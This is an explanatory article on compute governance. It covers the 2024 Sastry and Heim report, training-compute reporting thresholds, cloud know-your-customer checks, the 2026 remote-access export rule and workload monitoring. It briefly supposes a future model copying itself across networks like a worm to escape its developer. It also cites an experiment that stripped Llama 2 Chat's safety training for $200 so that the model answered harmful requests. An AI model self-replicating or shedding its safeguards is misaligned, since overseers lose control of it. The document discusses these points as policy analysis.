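# Girish Sastry and co-authors on compute visibility: reporting rules, cloud customer checks and chip registries

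## The 2024 report and its case for watching compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and seventeen co-authors published on 14 February 2024, examines how governments could govern artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. The authors use "compute", short for computing power, to mean both the processing used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it. Their central claim is that governments can govern AI more effectively through compute than through its other inputs. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, while advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make. One benefit of governing compute would be visibility, the authors' word for knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, and how.

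The nineteen authors worked at universities, at research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which five of them gave as an affiliation. The group includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. The authors are listed roughly in descending order of contribution, with Sastry first. Sastry, Heim and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge are the corresponding authors.

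### Sastry's other work

According to the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Girish Sastry worked on AI forecasting, compute governance and security policy on OpenAI's Policy Research team, and is now an independent researcher. His interest in measuring compute predates the report. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), two of his colleagues estimated how much compute went into training well-known AI systems after 2012, and found that the amount doubled every 3.4 months. An addendum of November 2019 extended the series back to 1959 and showed that, before 2012, the amount doubled only about every two years. OpenAI's web page names no author for the addendum, but Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, list Sastry as its first author, ahead of Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

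He is also listed as an author on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), but he is 44th of 59 in a list ordered roughly by contribution, which suggests he played a modest part. Two ideas in that paper return in the 2024 report. The paper suggested that cloud companies, which rent out compute and already check who their customers are, could extend those checks to cover the misuse of AI. It also called for at least one AI laboratory to account in detail for the compute used in a single project. An auditor with such figures could notice that a company owned more compute than it had declared, and ask what the rest was used for.

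Sastry seems to have made no public statement about compute since February 2024. NBC San Diego named him among the former OpenAI employees behind an April 2025 court brief, but the brief was about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business. Three of his co-authors, Robert Trager, Miles Brundage and Janet Egan, have continued the work by helping to write *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), on how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements.

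### How a training run uses compute

The AI models at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. In training, chips run examples through the network, measure each output's error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across an enormous body of text or images. This arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, would take a single chip far too long, so developers link thousands of AI chips (high-end processors built for data centres) into a cluster. Fast connections let the chips divide the work and exchange results.

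Running a finished model is called inference. One copy needs far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips. But popular services run many copies, and Sastry and colleagues estimated that inference already used most of the world's AI compute in 2024.

Two measures of compute are easy to confuse. Computing performance is a speed: the number of operations that a chip or a cluster can do per second. Training compute is a total: the number of operations that a whole training run takes. OpenAI compared the total to kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill, and on that comparison the speed corresponds to kilowatts. An outsider can estimate the total from the speed:

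total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of training × share of the peak that the chips reach in practice

When OpenAI estimated training compute from hardware and training time, it usually assumed that chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, this method gives about 5 × 10^17 operations from two graphics cards running for five and a half days. Counting the operations from the network's design gives nearly the same answer. At today's scale, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at a third of that peak, would do 10^26 operations in about 35 days. A cluster a tenth the size would need about 350 days. A regulator who knows what clusters exist can therefore work out which could train a given model in a reasonable time, but cannot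 tell from that alone whether anyone has done so.

### Why compute matters most at the frontier

The case for watching compute begins with how much of it the leading developers use. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. Chip performance per dollar took two years or more to double over that time, so most of the growth came from developers spending more money on more chips.

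The exact pace of growth depends on which systems one counts. Sevilla and colleagues used 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and found a doubling time of about six months instead of 3.4. They chose their recent systems partly by subjective judgement. The growth is large under any reasonable choice, however, and it has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, puts it at five times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, or one doubling every 5.2 months. Part of this growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Developers who want to keep up the pace would then need still more chips, which should make the largest projects harder to hide, unless they spread the work over several sites.

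Developers pay for this much compute because it improves their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which relate a model's compute, data and size to its error on the training task, such as predicting the next word. The relation tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Sastry and colleagues conclude that training compute is among the most reliable indicators of how much impact a system could have. But they concede that scaling laws predict the training error much better than they predict any particular skill, which can appear suddenly.

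One counterexample in OpenAI's figures is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It came out of a 2017 project that used less than one eight-hundredth of the compute OpenAI estimated for Google's 2016 translation system. Compute is therefore a poor guide to where the next important idea will come from, though it is a good guide to who can build the largest models.

### Four properties

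Watching compute is useful only if compute is both important and possible to watch. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can watch it, because it has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable. Sastry and co-authors give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a large power supply. The largest data centre that Epoch AI now knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 75 times that of the example. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images do not show what the chips are computing.

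Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do this with an algorithm once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Excludability helps with visibility as well as control. Anyone who wants to train a large model must own the chips or rent them from someone who does, so there is always an owner whom a government can ask.

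Sastry and co-authors overstate the third property, quantifiability. They describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. This is true of hardware, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. It is less true of training compute. Sastry and co-authors admit in a footnote that measures of it are not yet fully standardised, and Brundage and colleagues had explained why four years earlier: developers mix operations of different numerical precision, combine different kinds of chip, and build on previously trained models.

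Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. Nvidia has had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. New competitors would need many years and billions of dollars. As long as the supply chain stays this concentrated, a government could do much of its chip counting at a handful of firms.

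Sastry and colleagues also make a qualitative judgement of compute, data, algorithms and talent, grading each as high, medium or low on each property. Compute is high on all four properties, and no other input is high on any. Data is low on detectability and concentration of supply, and medium on the other two. Algorithms are low on detectability and excludability, and medium on the rest. Talent is low on quantifiability and medium on the rest.

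Talent is hard to quantify because nobody has a good unit for it. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field. Sastry and co-authors add that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may monitor or direct people. Their general case for watching compute has found a wider audience. In a brief, scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) called compute one of the most promising areas for verifying what frontier AI developers do.

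### Why rules on deployment come too late

In most industries, regulators concentrate on products and their use. They ban the sale of goods that fail a standard, or hold the maker liable for harm. If similar rules on deployment were enough for AI, governments would have much less reason to watch training. Sastry and colleagues expect any sensible regime to include such rules, but they give two reasons why these rules alone cannot guard against the worst risks.

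One reason is that nobody can find all the deployments. A copy of a model runs on little hardware, and once its weights are public, anyone can download them. Hackers or insiders can also steal secret weights, and the thieves may be criminals or hostile states that care little about the rules. The other reason is that a small deployment can do great damage. If one user gets a model to design a new pathogen, the design can spread without the model. A future model might copy itself across networks like a computer worm, possibly from inside the company that built it, before any release.

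If this is right, governments need to know about a dangerous model while it is still in training, when there is one large cluster to find instead of thousands of small ones. The argument is strongest for harms that are severe and hard to reverse, and much weaker for ordinary harms. Some of the authors agree. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and Belfield accept that penalties after the fact will often be the right tool, and reserve action in advance for cases such as catastrophes, where no one could compensate the victims.

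### Visibility and its four mechanisms

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three capacities that governments could gain by controlling compute. Visibility gives them information. Allocation changes who gets compute, as when a government gives university researchers time on a public supercomputer. Enforcement makes people follow rules, for example through chips that cannot link up into clusters above a certain size. Visibility is the mildest of the three, since by itself it stops no one from doing anything, but the other two depend on it. A court cannot punish a company for skipping a mandatory safety test if no one knows that the company trained a model, and states are unlikely to sign an agreement to limit AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals are complying.

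The authors describe four ways to increase visibility:

- Analysts can use public information about chips and data centres to estimate which companies and countries are able to build advanced AI.
- Governments can require developers and cloud providers to report large training runs, with know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who is renting the compute; US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already set up a version of this.
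- Chip makers, sellers and resellers can enter every transfer of an AI chip in an international registry, which auditors can search for chips that have gone astray.
- Regulators can monitor workloads to find out what kind of computation a cluster is running, ideally without seeing the data or the model.

The authors call these ideas "brief and exploratory" and disagree about which of them, if any, governments should adopt. They also state that being an author does not imply agreement with every claim, so none of the four mechanisms counts as Sastry's own demand. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write that many of the mechanisms have had only "cursory investigation", and that readers are right to suspect bias when several of the authors work for a company that builds frontier models.

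Supporters and critics of watching compute disagree on three questions. The first is whether training compute shows which developers matter, since better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. The second is whether governments can learn who rents compute, and for what, without exposing private data and trade secrets. The third is whether governments can know where the chips are when some buyers have strong reasons to hide them.

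## Reporting thresholds: does training compute show which developers matter?

A government can learn who is training a large model most directly by requiring developers to report it. Before October 2023, the US government usually heard about a new frontier model when the company announced it publicly. Locating data centres is not enough, because most developers rent their chips and an outsider cannot tell which customer is training what.

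Sastry and colleagues expect required reports to fill that gap. If a model caused harm, officials could work with the company hosting it to shut it down and find out who had deployed it. They add that if outside auditors could confirm the reports, a regulator might even be assured that nobody was building an excessively risky model. They also warn that the reports would attract spies.

Regulators can't examine every training run, so a reporting threshold has to identify the few that deserve attention. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training does this well only if the models trained with the most compute are generally the most dangerous. Sastry and colleagues think this is true of general-purpose frontier models but not of some narrow models.

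### The thresholds in the 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 turned the idea into a duty. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the order set numerical conditions, which applied until Commerce wrote its own:

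- For a model, training that used more than 10^26 operations.
- For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations.
- For a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and networking of over 100 gigabits per second between them.

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Cluster owners had to report the existence, location and computing power of each cluster. A separate provision covered foreign customers of US cloud companies.

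At peak speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 30 per cent of peak, the share that Sastry and colleagues assume, the run would take 39 days. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second, so the cluster would need about 101,000 of them. Scaled up from the 2024 report's figure for 20,000 chips, its power draw would be nearly 130 megawatts.

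A developer willing to wait could train a reportable model on a much smaller cluster. The cluster of 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the reportable size, would reach 10^26 operations in about 195 days at the same 30 per cent utilisation. The rule on clusters would therefore have missed some owners who could train such a model, leaving the government to rely on the developer's own report.

Sastry and colleagues argue that a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only large companies, since renting that much compute would cost "no less than $100 million". In their footnote, however, they calculate the cost of training GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their argument.

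### The proposed rule and the end of the order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began on 26 January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have to notify it of any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above the threshold, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

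The proposal also clarified how to measure compute. BIS would count two operations when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, though chips usually do this in one step. It would disregard the higher speeds that chip makers often quote, which assume the chip can skip zeros. The proposal defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with further examples or feedback. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

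BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that complying with the rule would take them a combined 5,000 hours of work a year. That is a small burden for companies of this size.

The legal basis was more contentious. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that governments had mostly used this power for one-off surveys, and that the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to using an emergency law for permanent reporting. Bullock thought the rule would survive in court because Congress had defined national defence so broadly and the companies with the best standing to sue did not want to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed compulsory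 reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI asked for limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use the information.

Bullock's one reservation was that a new administration could scrap the rule, which is roughly what happened. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to the legal database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and no final version seems to have followed. The government had the results of one survey, but nobody had an ongoing duty to update them.

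Federal officials have since sought visibility through agreements with developers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government has kept it confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under a White House accord made in September, which is also voluntary. Neither commitment involves reporting training runs or clusters.

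Officials can learn far more about a model's dangers by testing the finished model than by counting the operations used to train it. But these testing arrangements cover only companies that the government already knows about and that choose to take part, while a reporting threshold is meant to reveal the others too.

### What European and state laws require

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

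California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but they don't have to tell the state when a model crosses the compute threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which gives the state some information about unreleased models.

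New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and similar duties, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

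Of these four laws, only the European one appears to require developers to notify a government when a model crosses a compute threshold, and none seems to require owners to report their clusters. The American states use compute mainly to decide which developers their laws cover. They then rely on published frameworks and incident reports, so they would have no obvious way to know if a developer crossed the threshold in secret.

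### Is compute a fair proxy for risk?

The best-known critique of these thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers who set thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than twenty times as many weights. By the usual estimate, Llama 3 8B also took about a fifth as much compute to train.

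Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, and capabilities are an imperfect guide to how much harm will follow. The paper concludes that governments should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a more modest use of training compute, in which regulators treat it as a first filter and choose safety measures based on other evidence. They consider it the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with ability and risk, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but nobody can run them before the model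 exists.

This seems right for reporting, because a mistake does little harm. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time. Even if only 15 companies shared BIS's 5,000 hours, each would spend about 333 hours a year. The case is much weaker when the same threshold triggers a prohibition, because a false alarm could stop a useful model altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, though it also notes that innovation would soon put any fixed threshold out of date.

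Hooker is closer to this position than her paper's title suggests. She recommends thresholds that move over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. The remaining dispute is over how many dangerous models a filter based on compute would miss.

### Better algorithms and the moving frontier

A compute threshold becomes a worse filter as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it kept halving every eight months, an ability that took 10^26 operations in February 2024 would take about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is a twentieth of the American threshold and half of the European one.

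Sastry and colleagues reply that although matching GPT-4 becomes cheaper every year, building the most capable model of the day becomes more expensive. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the newest abilities will appear first at a handful of companies with enormous budgets, which will be easy to find. They accept that this would change if scaling stopped improving models.

Later evidence supports Sastry and co-authors on the frontier. In February 2024 they knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released a year later, used several times that amount. Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models had passed 10^26 by the end of 2026, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute, which is an argument for making them report it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning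 (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25.

The hardware has changed even faster. The threshold of 10^26 operations once exceeded the training compute of every known model, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site, could now reach it in under three days at 30 per cent of its peak.

Sastry and colleagues expected thresholds to become outdated and called for reviewing them at least once a year. Under newer laws, the European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. Kumar and Manning suggest a way to make the adjustment automatic. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

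At each yearly review, a regulator should raise the threshold if it wants to keep up with the frontier, but lower it if it wants to keep catching a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. That ability takes less compute to build over time, and is no less dangerous because other models have moved ahead. Sastry and colleagues do not claim that compute rules can hold back such abilities forever. They hope society will use the delay, and the larger models it can still oversee, to develop defences. A threshold is therefore a fair way to get early warning of new abilities, but a poor way to keep track of everyone who later acquires them.

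### Dangerous models that need little compute

Some models may be dangerous even if they use far less training compute than frontier models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins better than any human expert after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues worry that a later model trained on biological data with similarly little compute might identify new pathogens, though they do not say that AlphaFold 2 is itself a threat.

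The 2023 order tried to address this with a lower threshold for biological models, which one known model already seemed to exceed when the 2024 report appeared. AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it. A government could lower the threshold further, but the rule would then also cover many academic laboratories whose work is harmless.

A cheap change to an existing model can matter just as much. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one graphics processor and $200. The altered model answered most harmful requests. Counting fine-tuning compute, as BIS proposed, would not help, because $200 worth is a negligible part of the total. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules cannot address such cases and that other policies must do so.

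### Compute spent after pre-training

Thresholds date from a time when nearly all training compute went into pre-training, the first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Whether a threshold covers this later training depends mostly on how the rule defines training compute. BIS's proposal and California's law both count it, so a developer could not get below their thresholds by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

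A harder problem is that later training can make a smaller model better than a larger one. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the better model. Compute is therefore more useful for identifying which companies matter than for ranking their models. A regulator who ranked these two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order, but would easily have identified OpenAI as a developer to watch.

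The Chinese company DeepSeek is a more serious counterexample, because the filter would have missed the developer as well. Governments learned about its R1 model because DeepSeek chose to publish it in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's published figures imply that pre-training R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

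A training threshold does not count the compute used at inference, when people use a finished model. Developers can get better results without further training by having a model reason at length, or by running many copies in parallel and keeping the best answer. Reports on clusters are more useful for assessing inference capacity than reports on models. The 2023 order required owners to declare large clusters whatever they used them for, and Sastry and colleagues note that information about compute can show who has the most capacity for inference. No nationwide American law has replaced that requirement.

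### Training spread over many sites

Developers might also divide a training run among many smaller clusters. Slow connections between distant sites leave chips idle until results arrive from elsewhere, but methods that need less communication reduce this problem. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that progress on such methods would make it harder to tell which data centres matter, although they considered training across huge numbers of ordinary gaming chips infeasible at the time.

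The largest public demonstrations of distributed training began far below the reporting thresholds. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Even if the technique improves quickly, a developer would still have to pay for all the chips, and most organisations could not afford enough for a frontier run.

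Spreading a training run across several sites does not change the legal duty to report it, because the total number of operations stays the same, but it does weaken the cluster rule. The 2023 order's cluster rule covered only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have avoided it by building two smaller ones. BIS proposed to close that gap, but its new condition would still have left out sites with links slower than 300 gigabits per second. An honest developer would report such a run anyway, but a government would need information from the companies that rent out the chips to discover a run that a developer had hidden.

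## Cloud customers and workloads: what can be learned, and at what risk?

According to Sastry and colleagues, a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. Outsiders cannot tell which customers are training a model, but the cloud companies know, at least roughly, because they have to bill their customers.

### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

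Laws against money laundering require banks to establish who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted these checks to companies that rent out compute. The checks would apply only to customers who rent about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, or more. They would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into a total number of operations. It gets a warning when a customer reaches 50 per cent of the threshold, and another at 80 per cent.
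2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider establishes who it is. The company supplies its registration documents, a list of directors and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider checks these details against government registries, and cuts off access at the threshold if the checks are incomplete.
3. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the compute for. If it sublets any, the provider may look into the subtenants.
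4. The provider compares the customer with a high-risk profile written by the government. Warning signs include a place on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than leading models need.
5. The provider reports customers who fit the profile to the government, where a new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It keeps records on the others and watches for changes in how they use the chips.

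An ordinary American developer could pass these checks without the government receiving its name. The scheme is therefore less intrusive than the version in the 2024 report, in which providers report all large-scale use, but it gives officials less complete information.

Most of the work would be easy. Customers usually negotiate orders for thousands of chips with a sales team, and the contract specifies the chip type and how the provider should network them. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers will use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. But failed attempts and experiments can bring a project's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run, so a customer could cross the threshold even if the final run stays below it.

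Determined customers would try to hide, for example by dividing an order for compute among several providers or shell companies. Some bank customers did the same with cash, splitting large sums to avoid the reports American banks must file on transactions above $10,000. Cloud providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists, and a cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let two of them find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. Competition law might restrict such exchanges, however. Compute is harder to split than cash, since frontier training works best on one tightly connected cluster.

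Developers who own their chips are a bigger gap because they don't go through a cloud provider. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies could monitor themselves and keep similar records, which would be little more than a reporting duty on developers.

### The cloud rule that never took effect

American rules on cloud customers began with concern about hackers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an order requiring the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The 2023 order extended this requirement to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

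The department covered both orders in one draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. Providers would have had to run an identification programme for foreign customers and report any foreigners they knew to be training large models that might help with cyberattacks. According to Security Magazine, the rule would also have let the department bar particular foreigners, or people in particular countries, from using American cloud services.

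Only the second duty depended on the size of the model. The identity checks came from the 2021 order, which Egan and Heim had described as applying to all cloud infrastructure, so they would have covered foreigners who rented a single small server. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also complained that the draft did not explain what an adequate programme would look like, and that it misjudged how much providers can find out about their customers.

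In March 2025, AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the duty to report AI training lost its legal basis. The 2021 order seems to still be in force, since a notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended the national emergency behind it and listed it among the measures taken in response. The Commerce Department could probably still require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but no order now directs it to find out which of them train large models. Neither order covered American customers.

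### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company legally barred from buying advanced American chips could rent them in another country. In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, greatly narrows that exception.

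Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain one, and the Bureau will judge each application on its merits. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on social media.

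According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100, at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS adds together data centres linked so they can work as a whole, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by using several sites.

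A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards. The 2023 order's threshold for clusters was equivalent to about 101,000 of them. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, but in under six months they could perform as many as it took to pre-train DeepSeek R1's base model. The new rule would therefore cover an efficient Chinese developer that the older thresholds missed, as long as it rented its chips abroad.

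Data centres and chip exporters must investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A company's name seldom reveals who owns it, so an operator will probably have to question all its large customers to find the few this applies to. Chip exporters have had some practice, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had already published warning signs for them. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, one such sign is a buyer who gives no final delivery or installation address.

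A licence requirement makes a transaction illegal until the government approves it, whereas a reporting duty lets the customer go ahead and gives the government information. In the 2024 report's terms, a licence requirement is enforcement more than visibility, and it may produce little information. An operator that turns away Chinese customers, or keeps their use below the threshold, has no application to file, so BIS learns nothing about who else is renting the chips. The rule also concerns foreign data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States seems to fall outside it.

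Egan and Heim had recommended monitoring customers before restricting them. They would have refused large amounts of compute only to organisations on the US export blacklist that had no licence. They reasoned that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip, and that a blanket ban would encourage Chinese companies to find suppliers beyond American influence. The 2026 rule covers every Chinese company above the threshold, whatever its record, though it is not a complete ban. Its one general exemption, for recommender systems, depends on what the customer runs on the chips, which ownership records cannot show.

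### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud companies can't simply inspect what their customers are running. They promise confidentiality in their contracts, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Even direct access to a chip reveals only a stream of very basic instructions. Proposals for workload monitoring therefore rely on indirect evidence or on records that the customer agrees to show.

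Billing records are the simplest evidence, and providers already have them. The records put an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have done. Someone who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could, at peak speed, have performed about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the European threshold for training. But the records do not show whether a larger customer was training a new model or serving an existing one to millions of users.

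Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference. A cluster used for inference constantly exchanges data with customers over the internet, while one used for training mostly reads data stored on site. Egan and Heim left the reliability of such signals to future research. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because a model in training also spends much of its time producing answers. A customer could also generate misleading traffic to hide its activity. Unusual traffic is therefore a good reason to question a customer, but it doesn't prove what the customer is doing.

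Signed logs could provide stronger evidence. Sastry and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which AI chips help developers keep secure records of their workloads. A chip could sign each entry with a secret cryptographic key, so an inspector would notice if anyone had altered it. The inspector could then compare a developer's account of a training run with the chips' records. This would work only if nobody extracted the keys and the inspector knew about every chip, since a developer could run undeclared workloads on any chip the inspector didn't know about.

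"Proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a method for checking the training process. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model, and a checker repeats some of the training steps between them to see whether each version leads to the next. Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers could use such proofs to account for the compute used in a training run, and link the proofs to a particular data centre. Regulators could then see how much of the data centre's capacity remained unexplained. The basic method offers little privacy, because the checker needs some of the model's weights and training data.

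In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called many of these techniques "nascent". No regulator seems to have adopted signed logs or proof-of-learning since then, and the 2026 rule relies on inquiries about customers. Of the four methods, billing records are the only one a government could count on today.

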